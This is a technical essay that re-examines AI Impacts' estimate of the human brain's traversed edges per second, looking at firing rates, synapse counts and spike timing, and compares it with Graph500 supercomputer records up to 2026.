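3. Neurons and their supporting cells need 1.3 × 10^21 of this just to stay charged while at rest, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes.
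4. Pumping after one spike takes 2.2 × 10^9 molecules. The neocortex can therefore produce about 3 billion spikes per second. Among 19 billion neurons, that is 0.16 each, or one spike every six seconds.

Elsewhere Lennie says a spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP. The difference is probably deliberate, although AI Impacts took it for a small error. The larger figure includes releasing and recycling the chemical transmitter, about 9 per cent of the total, which Lennie counts separately from the pumps.

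The third step is the most sensitive to error because it subtracts one large number from another of similar size. If the pumps used 40 per cent of the energy instead of 50, almost nothing would remain for spikes, and the rate would fall eightfold to 0.02. If they used 60 per cent, it would rise to 0.30. With the highest published figure for glucose use, it would be 0.51. These changes are hard to reconcile with Lennie's claim that no single uncertainty has a large effect.

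The argument is better at ruling out high rates. Lennie set five assumptions at once to values that lower the energy per spike or raise the energy available, and still got only 0.94 spikes per second. On his best estimates, an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. AI Impacts calculated that even if all the brain's energy went on signalling, the estimate would rise by a factor of only 8, to about 1.3. The main remaining doubt is how much energy a spike uses, which Lennie scaled up from an analysis of rodent neurons. Human neurons are larger and have more synapses, and on his figures each spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as in a rat.

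Lennie's estimate covers only the neocortex. To extend it, AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* assumes that a region's energy use is proportional to its volume times its firing rate. With 80 per cent of the volume and 44 per cent of the energy in the neocortex, the rate for the whole brain is

0.80 × 0.16 / 0.44 = 0.29

Starting from 1 spike per second in the neocortex gives 1.82, hence the upper limit of about 2. But the two percentages used in the calculation are inconsistent. Lennie's 44 per cent is based on 475 grams of neocortex, which he estimates is about 37 per cent of the brain, while the 80 per cent is based on about twice as much. Replacing 80 per cent with 37 per cent lowers the two results to 0.13 and 0.84. AI Impacts called its calculation very rough, and this correction removes most of the reason for a figure above 1.

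### Why electrodes give higher rates

Direct recordings usually show much faster firing. One study that AI Impacts cites found averages of 3 to 4 spikes per second in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats, and 14 to 18 in awake macaques. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* uses rodent data with means of 1.5 to 4. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* gives a baseline rate of about 25 spikes per second for the main type of neuron in the auditory cortex.

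An electrode detects a neuron by its spikes, so a researcher may never notice one that stays silent. Large cells are also easier to detect than small ones, and the cat and macaque study used only cells that responded to images. In several experiments that AI Impacts reviewed, at least 90 per cent of neurons seemed too quiet to detect. If nine in ten neurons almost never fire, the true average is about a tenth of the recorded one. Dividing the cat and macaque figures by ten gives 0.3 to 1.8, which overlaps with the energy-based estimates.

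This correction is crude, because the share of silent neurons varies between regions and experiments. A firing rate that is normal in a rat could also be too high for a person to sustain, because human cortex uses about a third as much glucose per gram as rat cortex and needs more energy for each spike.

Although neurons average 0.16 spikes per second, a typical neuron may be silent at most moments, while a few active ones produce most of the spikes. Lennie takes 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 per second, as a strong signal. The energy budget allows one neuron in 312 to fire at that rate if all the others are silent. Even in visual cortex stimulated by a flickering pattern, where glucose use rises by about half, he thinks that probably only one neuron in 63 fires at this rate. An electrode that picks up one of these active neurons will record a rate hundreds of times the overall average.

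### Busy neurons, small neurons

Uneven firing matters because AI Impacts averaged firing rates over neurons instead of over synapses. Suppose one neuron fires three times per second and has 9,000 outgoing synapses, while another fires once per second and has 1,000. Their mean rate is 2 and they have 10,000 synapses in total, so the formula gives 20,000 synaptic events per second, but the true number is 28,000. If the synapse counts were swapped, the true number would be 12,000.

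In general, the product needs multiplying by

1 + ρ × v_r × v_k

where ρ is the correlation between a neuron's firing rate and its number of outgoing synapses, and v_r and v_k are the standard deviations of those two quantities, each divided by its mean. If one neuron in ten does all the firing, at equal rates, v_r is 3. With 0.5 for v_k, a modest correlation of 0.3 would raise the result by 45 per cent, and a correlation of −0.3 would lower it by as much.

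AI Impacts did not determine the sign or size of the correlation between how often a neuron fires and how many synapses it has. The brain's energy supply limits the resulting error, however, because about half the energy for a spike is used at the synapses it reaches. If neurons that fire often had unusually many synapses, their spikes would use more energy and the brain could sustain fewer of them.

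The number of synapses per neuron varies most in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Its tiny granule cells make up most of the brain's neurons. AI Impacts says they have only a handful of synapses each, while a Purkinje cell, a much larger neuron in the same region, can have up to 200,000. But these figures count incoming connections, and the formula requires outgoing ones. A granule cell's axon makes many more connections than the cell receives, mostly onto Purkinje cells.

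Even so, counting every neuron equally would give the cerebellum too much weight. AI Impacts' lowest total is 1.8 × 10^14 synapses. Suppose 1.4 × 10^14 of them are in the neocortex, which has 20 billion neurons, and 0.4 × 10^14 are in the rest of the brain, which has 66 billion. If cortical neurons fire 0.16 times per second and all the others fire once per second, the average rate is 0.80 over neurons but only 0.35 over synapses. If the others fire 0.05 times per second, the averages are 0.08 and 0.14. Using the neuron average in place of the synapse average can thus be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction. AI Impacts partly avoided this problem by weighting regions by volume, which probably tracks the number of synapses more closely than the number of neurons does.

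### Spikes that release nothing

A spike can reach a synapse without releasing any transmitter, so the next neuron receives no signal. If a fraction f of arrivals fail in this way, the number of signals that get across is

S × r × (1 − f)

Lennie assumed that half of the signals arriving at synapses fail to be transmitted. Applying that rate to AI Impacts' range gives 0.9 × 10^13 to 3.2 × 10^14 TEPS. A failure rate of 20 per cent gives 1.4 × 10^13 to 5.1 × 10^14, and a rate of 80 per cent gives 0.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^14.

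Multiplying by 1 − f alone exaggerates the effect when the firing rate comes from an energy budget. A failed release saves energy, so the brain can afford more spikes. Lennie's supplement gives the affordable rate at three levels of failure, and multiplying it by the share that succeeds gives the signals passed on by an average synapse:

| Spikes that fail to release transmitter | Affordable spikes per second | Signals passed on per second |
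|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.096 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.080 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 0.048 |

Reliability varies fourfold in the table, but the signals passed on only twofold.

Lennie cites experiments on slices of rat cortex in which fewer than 20 per cent of spikes failed at near body temperature when the neurons fired infrequently. Human synapses may be at least as reliable. The review *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* describes large release sites and stocks of transmitter in the deeper layers of human cortex, which is consistent with high reliability. But such recordings usually measure the combined transmission between two neurons, which often share several synapses. If five synapses each fail independently 70 per cent of the time, all five fail together only 17 per cent of the time. The failure rate of a single synapse could therefore be well above 20 per cent,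 and Lennie's 50 per cent is a reasonable middle value.

### Other inputs, other results

The firing rate that the energy budget allows also depends on the number of synapses. Lennie assumed 700 million per cubic millimetre, two and a half times Tang's density, and so gave each neuron 17,500 synapses instead of about 7,000. With Tang's density, each spike would trigger two-fifths as many releases, the same reduction as when the failure rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the allowed rate would again be 0.24 spikes per second. With the density from Shapson-Coe and colleagues, it would be about 0.28. Because neurons with fewer synapses use less energy per spike and can fire more often, an error in the synapse count partly cancels out when the count is multiplied by the rate. The errors don't cancel this way in AI Impacts' estimate, which takes the rate and the count from different sources.

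In the table below, the rows for individual microscope studies use the neocortical totals given earlier, AI Impacts' multipliers of 1.3 and 2.3 to scale them to the whole brain, and the firing rate that fits each density. All rows except the one marked otherwise count every arriving spike.

| Inputs | Synapses (10^14) | Spikes per second | TEPS (10^13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, low end | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
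| AI Impacts, high end | 3.2 | 2 | 64 |
| AI Impacts' synapses, Lennie's best estimate | 1.8–3.2 | 0.16 | 2.9–5.1 |
| The same, with half of spikes failing | 1.8–3.2 | 0.16 | 1.4–2.6 |
| AI Impacts' synapses, Lennie's most generous assumptions | 1.8–3.2 | 0.94 | 17–30 |
| Density from Shapson-Coe and colleagues | 1.2–2.0 | 0.28 | 3.4–5.6 |
| Density from Tang and colleagues | 2.1–3.8 | 0.24 | 5.0–9.1 |
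| Density from Cano-Astorga and colleagues | 4.4–10.4 | 0.16 | 7.0–17 |
| AI Impacts' synapses, recorded rodent rates | 1.8–3.2 | 1.5–4 | 27–128 |
| AI Impacts' synapses, recorded macaque rates | 1.8–3.2 | 14–18 | 252–576 |

The rodent and macaque rows have the weakest support, since they combine biased recordings with rates that a human brain probably can't sustain. The three microscope rows are the most consistent, because each uses a firing rate that fits its own synapse density. Their synapse totals differ almost ninefold, but their results range only fivefold, from about 3 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 TEPS. Tang's count is the best starting point because of its sampling, and it gives 5 to 9 × 10^13. If only spikes that release transmitter should count, these figures fall by roughly half. The top of AI Impacts' range is much harder to defend, because with its own synapse counts, anything above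 3 × 10^14 needs a higher firing rate than Lennie reached even when all five assumptions favoured a high rate.

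## Whether a spike at a synapse equals a traversed edge

Multiplying the number of synapses by their firing rate gives synaptic events per second. To compare that number with a Graph500 score, AI Impacts assumed that traversing an edge is enough to replicate a spike, and that a computer would traverse the brain's graph about as fast as the benchmark's. It acknowledged that either assumption could be wrong. Some differences between the benchmark and the brain's task make computers look faster than they would be at the brain's task, and others make them look slower.

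### What happens at an edge

In the four-neuron graph from the introduction, A has synapses onto B and C, and B and C each have a synapse onto D. A benchmark search from A finds B and C, then finds D through B, say, and records B as D's parent. The edge from C to D leads to no new neuron, because the program has already found D. The search then ends, and each of the four edges counts once toward the score.

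In a brain, if neuron A fires five times in a second, its two synapses carry ten events. The spike from C matters to D even if the one from B arrives first, because a neuron adds up its inputs and may need both spikes before it fires. Each synapse has a strength, or weight, which sets how much its spikes count and can change with use. Spikes can travel round a loop and set off the same neuron again, while a search finds each vertex only once. A synapse transmits in one direction, while a program can follow a benchmark edge either way.

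The difference in direction makes some machines look slower than they are. Buluç, Beamer and colleagues (2017) explain in *Distributed-Memory Breadth-First Search on Massive Graphs* that a top-down search examines each edge from both ends, so it makes two checks for every edge counted in the score.

Skipped edges have the opposite effect, and it can be much larger. A program that also searches bottom-up may need to examine only one edge for each vertex it finds. The largest benchmark graphs have about 60 edges for every vertex that has any, so the score could be up to about 60 times the number of edges examined. The true factor for a given machine is lower, and it is usually unknown because Graph500 doesn't require entrants to report how many edges they examined. A program that delivers spikes can't skip edges this way, because every event changes the receiving neuron's total.

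Weights make a smaller difference. Bader and colleagues give the size of the benchmark's scale-42 graph as 844 terabytes without weights and 1,407 terabytes with them. Reading a synapse and its weight would therefore move about 1.7 times as much data as reading a plain edge, and a synapse that changes also requires a write.

AI Impacts counted only communication between neurons, and said that this might underestimate the brain's total because signals also pass within each neuron. It expected the omission to matter little for long-distance communication, because it thought nearly all of that took place between neurons.

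### How much a spike can convey

AI Impacts was more concerned about timing. A spike can arrive at many distinguishable moments, so it might convey more information than an edge traversal does. One author guessed that this would make less than about a factor of two difference. He argued that doubling the number of possible moments adds only one bit to the message, but said they had not investigated the question.

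The argument about doubling is correct, but it doesn't show that the total is small. Suppose time runs in short steps and a neuron has probability p of firing in each one. If its spikes are independent of each other, the most information that each spike can convey, in bits, is

log₂(1/p) + ((1 − p)/p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

For a neuron that fires once per second, with steps of one millisecond, p is 0.001 and the result is 11.4 bits. Steps of ten milliseconds give 8.1 bits. At Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes per second, one-millisecond steps give 14 bits. These are upper limits because they assume that the receiving neurons use every difference in timing. In the search, checking whether a vertex already has a parent yields at most one bit, so the gap could be about tenfold rather than twofold on this comparison.

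The brain's TEPS figure counts synaptic events, and a neuron sends the same spike to all its synapses. AI Impacts' lowest synapse count implies about 2,100 synapses per neuron. Dividing the 11.4 bits in a spike among 2,100 events gives each about 0.005 bits of new information, far less than the one bit from a check. Whether a spike conveys more information than a traversal therefore depends on whether we count the copies.

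The size of the message is a better guide to the load on a computer's network. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, and recording when it spiked within a given second, to the nearest millisecond, takes ten more. The program that Buluç and colleagues describe sends each edge as two 64-bit numbers, one for each endpoint, or 128 bits in all. A spike message could be less than half that size, and the sender would need to send only one copy to each node that holds any of the receiving neurons. AI Impacts' guess is therefore safe for network traffic, though not for the reason it gave.

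### The size of the graph

AI Impacts noted that the largest benchmark graphs had about twenty times as many vertices as the brain has neurons. Many of those vertices have no edges, because the generator heavily favours others. In *An In-Depth Analysis of Stochastic Kronecker Graphs*, Seshadhri, Pinar and Kolda (2011) calculated that the share without edges is 51 per cent at scale 26 and 74 per cent at scale 42. No search can reach these vertices, and the rest have more edges each than the nominal 16.

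The next table gives estimates of the number of connected vertices based on those shares, including for the scales that Seshadhri and colleagues did not calculate. The brain's row uses 86 billion neurons and AI Impacts' range for the number of synapses.

| Graph | All vertices | Vertices with an edge | Edges | Edges per connected vertex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, scale 37 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 0.4 × 10^11 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 50 |
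| Benchmark, scale 38 | 2.7 × 10^11 | 0.8 × 10^11 | 4.4 × 10^12 | 53 |
| Benchmark, scale 41 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 0.6 × 10^12 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 59 |
| Benchmark, scale 43 | 8.8 × 10^12 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 64 |
| Human brain | 0.9 × 10^11 | 0.9 × 10^11 | 1.8–3.2 × 10^14 | 2,100–3,700 |

A scale-37 graph is the smallest with at least as many vertices in total as the brain has neurons. When only connected vertices count, a scale-38 graph comes closest to the brain's neuron count, but its edges number only about a fortieth of AI Impacts' lowest synapse count.

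The largest graph near the top of the Graph500 list comes much closer to the brain's synapse count. RIKEN (2025) reported about 204 trillion TEPS for Fugaku in June 2025, on a graph that Graph500 lists as scale 43. That graph has 1.4 × 10^14 edges, about a fifth fewer than AI Impacts' lowest synapse count. A scale-44 graph, with 2.8 × 10^14 edges, would cover the low end of the synapse range, and the high end would need scale 45. NVIDIA's faster run used a scale-41 graph, which has between a fifth and a ninth as many edges as the brain has synapses.

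A machine could thus match the brain in TEPS without enough memory to store the brain's graph. At the 16 bytes per edge that Bader and colleagues allow for 64-bit vertex numbers, a plain list of the brain's synapses would need 2.9 to 5.1 petabytes. Fugaku has 4.9 petabytes of memory, according to its entry. A more compact format would save space, and a directed synapse needs to be stored only once, whereas the program by Buluç and colleagues stores each undirected edge twice. Storing weights and the state of each neuron would offset some of this saving.

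### Many edges per vertex

AI Impacts expected the number of edges per vertex to make little difference. It counted links in both directions and gave 32 per vertex for the benchmark and 3,600 to 6,400 for the brain, a gap of more than a hundredfold. Excluding vertices with no edges raises the benchmark's figure at scale 42 to about 124 and narrows the gap to between 30-fold and 50-fold.

It argued that ten connected vertices with ten links each can stand in for one vertex with about ninety links, so the total number of edges matters more than how they are grouped. This depends on how the ten connect to each other. If they form a chain, the nine edges between them use 18 of the 100 link ends, and 82 lead elsewhere. If each of the ten connects to all the others, only ten lead elsewhere. The argument works better for a sparse, shuffled graph. Merging the connected vertices of Fugaku's scale-43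 graph in groups of about 26 would give roughly as many vertices as the brain has neurons, with over 1,600 edges each.

AI Impacts also reasoned that search time grows in proportion to the number of edges and does not depend on the degree, the number of links per vertex. Measurements on a single computer contradict this. *A New Perspective of Graph Data and A Generic and Efficient Method* (2020) reports scores of 21.4, 35.7 and 56.2 GTEPS for graphs of scale 26 with 8, 16 and 32 edges per vertex. The searches took about 25, 30 and 38 milliseconds, so searching a graph with four times as many edges took only about 50 per cent longer. If each extra edge kept adding as much time as it did between 16 and 32 edges per vertex, the score would level off at about 130 GTEPS, nearly four times the score at the benchmark's usual 16. This is only a rough guide because it rests on three measurements from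 one machine.

The number of messages explains why the effect could be larger still on a supercomputer. Buluç and colleagues show that the data sent by a top-down search grows with the number of edges, while for a bottom-up search it grows with the number of vertices. They arrange the processors in a square grid with p on each side. For a graph with k edges per vertex and a search with s bottom-up rounds, the ratio of top-down to bottom-up traffic is about

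(p + 4k) / (s × (2p + 1)/64 + 2)

With 128 processors on each side, three bottom-up rounds and 16 edges per vertex, searching bottom-up sends about 14 times less data. With the brain's 2,100 edges per vertex, it would send about 600 times less.

A supercomputer would therefore probably get a higher TEPS score on a graph as dense as the brain's than on the benchmark's own graph. But most of the increase would come from edges that the program never examined, and edges can't be skipped when delivering spikes. The published score is less misleading than the higher one for comparisons with spikes.

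AI Impacts expected the work in practice to grow in proportion to edges × log(edges), because each edge takes longer to specify in a larger graph. This would hardly affect the comparison, since going from the scale-41 graph that Sequoia searched to one with the brain's 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 edges would raise the work per edge by only 5 to 7 per cent.

Some Graph500 entries fit the rule and others do not. Polymer2, a single computer in China, scored 356 GTEPS at scale 29 and 350 at scale 30, a fall of 1.6 per cent where the rule predicts 3. IBM's BlueGene/Q machines scored 172 GTEPS with 512 nodes at scale 33 and 1,427 with 4,096 nodes at scale 36. Eight times the hardware gave 8.3 times the score, while the rule predicts 7.4. On Fugaku, however, going from a sixteenth of the machine to all of it cut the speed per node by 53 per cent, and the rule accounts for only 9. Once a machine is large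 enough for its network to be the main constraint, the overhead of sending messages affects speed per node far more than the logarithm does.

The work of processing the brain's graph should be easier to divide evenly, at least if all its neurons were equally active, because its edges are less concentrated at a few vertices. AI Impacts observed that both graphs have some highly connected vertices, but the benchmark's hubs have far more edges. The generator's probabilities imply that the largest hub at scale 41 has hundreds of millions of edges, while a Purkinje cell, one of the best-connected neurons, has at most about 200,000 incoming synapses.

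### Short connections

Most synapses in the cortex join nearby neurons, so a programmer could store neighbouring neurons on the same node and keep much of the traffic off the network. In the benchmark, shuffling makes this impossible at first, and the program can't restore much of the lost locality because, as Buluç and colleagues point out, these graphs lack good separators (places to cut a graph into large pieces without cutting many edges).

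AI Impacts expected traversal in the brain to be "somewhat easier" if the brain has more local connections, but thought the effect would be small. The size of the effect depends on how much cortex each node holds. If the 590 cubic centimetres of neocortex that Tang and colleagues measured were divided among Fugaku's 152,064 nodes, each node would hold about 3.9 cubic millimetres. With a cortex about 2.5 millimetres thick, that is a patch 1.2 millimetres across. With the 1,024 nodes of NVIDIA's run, each patch would be about 15 millimetres across.

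A connection that runs one millimetre along the cortex in a random direction would leave a Fugaku patch 82 per cent of the time, but one of the larger patches on NVIDIA's system only 8 per cent of the time. If one connection in ten were long enough to leave any patch and the other nine were one millimetre long, about 17 per cent of connections would cross between nodes on NVIDIA's system and 83 per cent on Fugaku. Compared with a shuffled graph, in which nearly all connections cross between nodes, network traffic would fall nearly sixfold on NVIDIA's system and by a factor of only 1.2 on Fugaku. If a quarter of connections were long, the reduction on NVIDIA's system would be about threefold.

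These proportions are assumptions for illustration, but they show that locality helps much more on a few large nodes than on many small ones. Even on Fugaku, many connections leaving a node would go only to the next patch, and a message to a nearby node usually uses fewer resources than one across the whole machine.

Keeping traffic inside a node can greatly increase the traversal rate. On the June 2025 list, the Berlin cluster Lise reached 5,424 GTEPS with 1,270 Intel nodes, or 4.3 GTEPS per node. Polymer2, which has fewer processor cores than one Lise node, reached 350 GTEPS on a graph held entirely in its own memory. Its rate per node was about 80 times Lise's, and its graph had five times as many vertices as each Lise node's share. The two ran different programs, so the network does not account for the whole difference.

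AI Impacts also ignored the possibility that short connections carry more spikes than long ones. It knew of no reason to expect this, but if they do, even less traffic would need to cross the network.

### A thousand deadlines a second

AI Impacts compared totals per second without assuming when within the second each event has to happen. A Graph500 score depends only on how long the whole search takes. In a brain, a spike that arrives late may fail to make the next neuron fire, so a computer that keeps pace with a brain has to deliver the events in many small batches, each on time.

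At an average of one spike per second per neuron, AI Impacts' synapse counts imply 180 to 320 billion synaptic events per millisecond. About 86 million neurons, or one in every thousand, fire in that millisecond to produce them. At Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes per second, there would be 29 to 51 billion events per millisecond.

If the computer works in one-millisecond steps, it must deliver each batch of spikes before the neurons can respond, so all its nodes must coordinate 1,000 times a second. A benchmark search needs far less coordination. *Parallel Breadth-First Search on Distributed Memory Systems* (2011) reports a diameter of less than 10 for graphs of this type, compared with about 140 for a map of links between British web pages. A search therefore takes about ten rounds at most. Fugaku's scale-43 search lasts about 0.69 seconds, or roughly 70 milliseconds per round, and NVIDIA's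 about 0.09 seconds, or 9 milliseconds per round.

The time for one step is roughly

d + E / T

where d is the fixed delay for sending messages and waiting, E is the number of events in the step and T is the machine's speed in events per second. At 410 trillion per second, NVIDIA's system would need 0.44 milliseconds for 180 billion events and 0.78 for 320 billion. That leaves at most 0.56 or 0.22 milliseconds for the delay. Fugaku, at 204 trillion, would need 0.88 milliseconds for the smaller batch and 1.57 for the larger, which is already too slow.

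If a machine must complete each step in one millisecond, a fixed delay of 0.5 milliseconds per step doubles the TEPS it needs to keep up, and a delay of 0.9 milliseconds raises it tenfold. If the delay is longer than the step, the machine can't keep up at any TEPS.

This calculation also generously assumes that the machine can process a small batch at its full benchmark speed. With only one neuron in a thousand firing, each step would resemble the first or last rounds of a search more than the three or four bottom-up rounds in the middle, which save most of the work. Bottom-up rounds also involve a long series of exchanges between processors. In the arrangement by Buluç and colleagues, with 128 processors on each side of the grid, at least 128 exchanges must happen in a row. Fitting them into a millisecond would leave less than 8 microseconds for each.

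Two things loosen the deadlines. Spikes take time to travel along an axon, so a program could collect those bound for distant neurons and send them in larger batches, with fewer pauses. A simulation that may run slower than real time has no deadline in the ordinary sense, though it still has to process each step in order.

### Peak and average

A machine's score is the best speed its owners achieved on a task they had prepared it for, while the brain's figure is an average over everything it does. AI Impacts compared the two without adjusting for this difference.

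Programmers can raise a score a great deal by tuning. Fugaku's score nearly doubled from 102,955 GTEPS in 2020 to 204,068 in 2025, with slightly fewer nodes. RIKEN's search program tunes its settings adaptively, according to *Performance Analysis of HPC applications on the Aurora Supercomputer* (2025). But Fugaku averaged only about 1,300 GTEPS, less than a hundredth of its score, over the whole scale-43 run, which included nearly two hours spent building the graph.

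A peak figure for the brain could be defined in several ways. Lennie estimates that in stimulated visual cortex one neuron in 63 fires at 50 spikes per second, which averages 0.79 spikes per second per neuron, five times the resting rate. The table applies this and two other rates to AI Impacts' synapse counts.

| Level of activity | Spikes per second | TEPS |
|---|---|---|
| Lennie's average | 0.16 | 2.9–5.1 × 10^13 |
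| Whole brain as active as stimulated visual cortex | 0.79 | 1.4–2.5 × 10^14 |
| Every neuron giving a strong signal | 50 | 0.9–1.6 × 10^16 |

The brain's energy supply could not sustain the rate in the last row, but its wiring could probably carry that much traffic briefly, since individual neurons do fire at that rate. The last row is therefore the closest to what the benchmark measures, which is how much traffic a system can carry when a task makes full use of it. On this reading, AI Impacts' range understates the brain's capacity by a factor of at least 14. The brain has this spare capacity because each connection has its own synapse, while a computer sends all its traffic through shared links. But the computer is more flexible, because, as AI Impacts noted, a computer with a given score can represent many different graphs, and nobody knows how to use a brain that way.

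A simulation doesn't need capacity that the brain never uses, but it does have to handle the busiest moments. Local peaks in activity make it harder to reduce network traffic by keeping short connections within a node. If one node holds a patch of visual cortex that is five times as active as the rest, all the other nodes have to wait for it at every step. The programmer can avoid this by scattering each patch's neurons over many nodes, but then their short connections have to cross the network.

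## When supercomputers reached the brain's range, and at what cost

AI Impacts estimates that the brain performs at between 18,000 and 640,000 GTEPS (billions of TEPS). The leading Graph500 score passed the bottom of this range in November 2014 and was still below the top in November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of traversing an edge on a large machine fell far more slowly than AI Impacts had predicted.

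### The record series

The table shows how the leading score on Graph500's lists has grown, with each score as a share of the brain's highest figure.

| List | Leading machine | GTEPS | Share of 640,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | Intrepid | 81 | 0.01% |
| June 2014 | K computer | 17,977 | 2.8% |
| November 2014 | Sequoia | 23,751 | 3.7% |
| July 2015 | K computer | 31,302 | 4.9% |
| June 2020 | Fugaku (part of the machine) | 70,980 | 11% |
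| November 2020 | Fugaku | 102,955 | 16% |
| May 2023 | Fugaku | 137,096 | 21% |
| November 2024 | Fugaku | 204,068 | 32% |
| November 2025 | NVIDIA's H100 system in Dallas | 410,000 | 64% |

Intrepid's 81 GTEPS comes from the June 2019 list, so the machine may have been slower in 2010, when it ranked first because of the size of the graph it searched. The K computer's 31,302 GTEPS is the harmonic mean, which is lower than the median.

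Fugaku's November 2020 score of 102,955 was unchanged on 30 May 2022, according to a certificate from Graph500 (2022). The next certificate, from Graph500 (2023), shows 137,096 on 24 May 2023, and a slightly later Graph500 list shows 138,867. Fugaku passed 200,000 in November 2024, according to Fujitsu's Japanese press release *富士通など、世界初 スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」を用いてグラフ解析性能200 TeraTEPSを突破* (2024). It came first again with the same score in June 2025, its eleventh first place in a row by RIKEN's count, but dropped to second in November 2025, according to RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for “Fugaku” (November 2025)* (2025).

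From Sequoia to NVIDIA's run, the record grew about 17-fold in 11 years, or tenfold every nine years. The growth came in jumps. No machine on the lists beat the K computer's 2015 score until June 2020, when Fugaku more than doubled it using only part of the machine. The whole machine reached 102,955 that November, and better software later nearly doubled that.

Software also helped NVIDIA. The June 2025 Graph500 list ranks the Dallas system second, with 126,815 GTEPS on 512 nodes. The winning run in November used about twice as many nodes and was 3.2 times as fast. Since doubling the hardware normally less than doubles the score, better software or settings must account for a factor of at least 1.6.

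NVIDIA's system was still first in June 2026, according to *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary of the rankings by Japan's science ministry, MEXT. China's LineShine entered in second place and Fugaku was third. The summary gives no scores, but LineShine must have beaten Fugaku's 204,068. NVIDIA could have improved its score by then, so the current record may be higher than 410,000, the latest known.

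### When the scores crossed the brain's range

The K computer came within 23 GTEPS of the bottom of the brain's range in June 2014, and Sequoia became the first to reach the range that November. The estimate for the brain is much too uncertain for those five months to matter.

The geometric mean is a more useful midpoint for such a wide range than the ordinary average. It is the square root of 18,000 × 640,000, or about 107,000 GTEPS, which is six times the bottom of the range and a sixth of the top. Fugaku's November 2020 score was 4 per cent below this midpoint, and the machine passed it between the certificates of May 2022 and May 2023. The ordinary average is 329,000 GTEPS, more than half the top figure, and NVIDIA's machine was the first to pass it, in November 2025.

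No listed machine had reached the top of the range by then. If the record kept growing at its average rate since 2014, it would reach 640,000 in the second half of 2027, but the series has a five-year gap, which makes it a poor basis for a forecast.

The dates also depend on the inputs used to calculate the brain's figure. For each of the other estimates in the section on that calculation, the next table shows the first list in the record series with a score at least that high.

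| Inputs for the brain | GTEPS | Low end reached by | High end reached by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' range | 18,000–640,000 | November 2014 | Not reached (64%) |
| AI Impacts' synapses, Lennie's best firing rate | 29,000–51,000 | July 2015 | June 2020 |
| The same, with half of spikes failing | 14,000–26,000 | June 2014 | July 2015 |
| Density from Shapson-Coe and colleagues | 34,000–56,000 | June 2020 | June 2020 |
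| Density from Tang and colleagues | 50,000–91,000 | June 2020 | November 2020 |
| Density from Cano-Astorga and colleagues | 70,000–170,000 | June 2020 | November 2024 |
| AI Impacts' synapses, Lennie's most generous assumptions | 170,000–300,000 | November 2024 | November 2025 |
| AI Impacts' synapses, recorded rodent rates | 270,000–1,280,000 | November 2025 | Not reached (32%) |
| AI Impacts' synapses, recorded macaque rates | 2,520,000–5,760,000 | Not reached (16%) | Not reached (7%) |

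Tang's density comes from the best sampling, and it implies that supercomputers reached both ends of the brain's range in 2020. Counting only the spikes that release transmitter would roughly halve the estimate, and the K computer would then have reached the low end in 2015. The date is less sensitive than the estimate because of the long gap between records, so any estimate between 31,302 and 102,955 GTEPS gives a date in 2020.

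Skipped edges could move the dates much further, because they can inflate a score on the largest graphs up to about 60-fold. If NVIDIA's program examined one edge in 23, it examined about 18,000 billion edges per second, which is the bottom of AI Impacts' range. If it examined a smaller share, its actual rate was below the range.

Supercomputers also reach the brain's figure later if that figure is defined as a peak, because the peak with every neuron giving a strong signal is 22 to 39 times NVIDIA's record.

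Fugaku still had the highest score in November 2025 among runs on graphs of at least scale 43, the closest to the brain's number of synapses. Its score was 32 per cent of the top of the brain's range.

### "30 times faster"

The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported the estimate in 2015 under the headline "Estimate: Human Brain 30 Times Faster than Best Supercomputers". The figure of 30 applies only to the top of the brain's range. It is rounded up from 27, which is 640,000 divided by Sequoia's 23,751.

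At the bottom of the range, the brain's score would have been 0.76 times Sequoia's, making Sequoia about a third faster. At the range's geometric midpoint, the brain would have been 4.5 times as fast as Sequoia. With Tang's density, it would have been two to four times as fast.

AI Impacts concluded that, if communication is the main bottleneck, the supercomputers of 2015 had probably either matched a brain or fallen short of one by a factor of about thirty at most. The headline presented the worst case as the finding and left out the condition about communication.

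If the same calculation used the record set by NVIDIA's system, now the best listed machine, the brain would be 1.6 times as fast as that system at the top of the brain's estimated range. At the bottom of the range, the system would be 23 times as fast as the brain.

### Machines that never entered

Computers may have been able to reach each score before it appeared on a Graph500 list, because entry is voluntary and a good score requires the owner to spend time on a search program and give up other use of the machine during the run.

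Many of the most powerful computers don't appear near the top of the Graph500 list. MEXT's summary lists the ten fastest machines on Linpack in June 2026. Six of them, including El Capitan in California, JUPITER Booster in Germany and Microsoft's Eagle, are missing from its Graph500 top tens for both that month and the previous November. Wisteria, a Japanese machine that scored 16,118 GTEPS in June 2025, was tenth on both lists. Any of the six would very probably have beaten that score with a competent search, so their owners most likely never entered them.

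Some owners submit results for only part of a machine. The American supercomputer Summit is on the June 2025 list with 7,666 GTEPS, but the entry covers 2,048 nodes and leaves out their GPUs, which provide most of Summit's computing power.

Hardware can also exist for years before anyone writes a program that uses it well. NVIDIA's Eos system in Santa Clara and the Dallas system both have H100 GPUs. Eos reached 94 GTEPS per node with NVIDIA's standard graph software, while the Dallas system reached 248 per node in June 2025 and about 400 in November. The three runs used graphs of different sizes and the two systems have different networks, so software may not explain the whole difference. Graph500 dates both systems to 2023. If the Dallas system had its full size from the start, hardware capable of 410,000 GTEPS was running two years before the record.

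AI data centres now hold far more hardware than the listed machines. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s at the largest known sites (ITPro, *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, 2026). NVIDIA's record run used 8,192 H100s, about 1/1,900 of that total.

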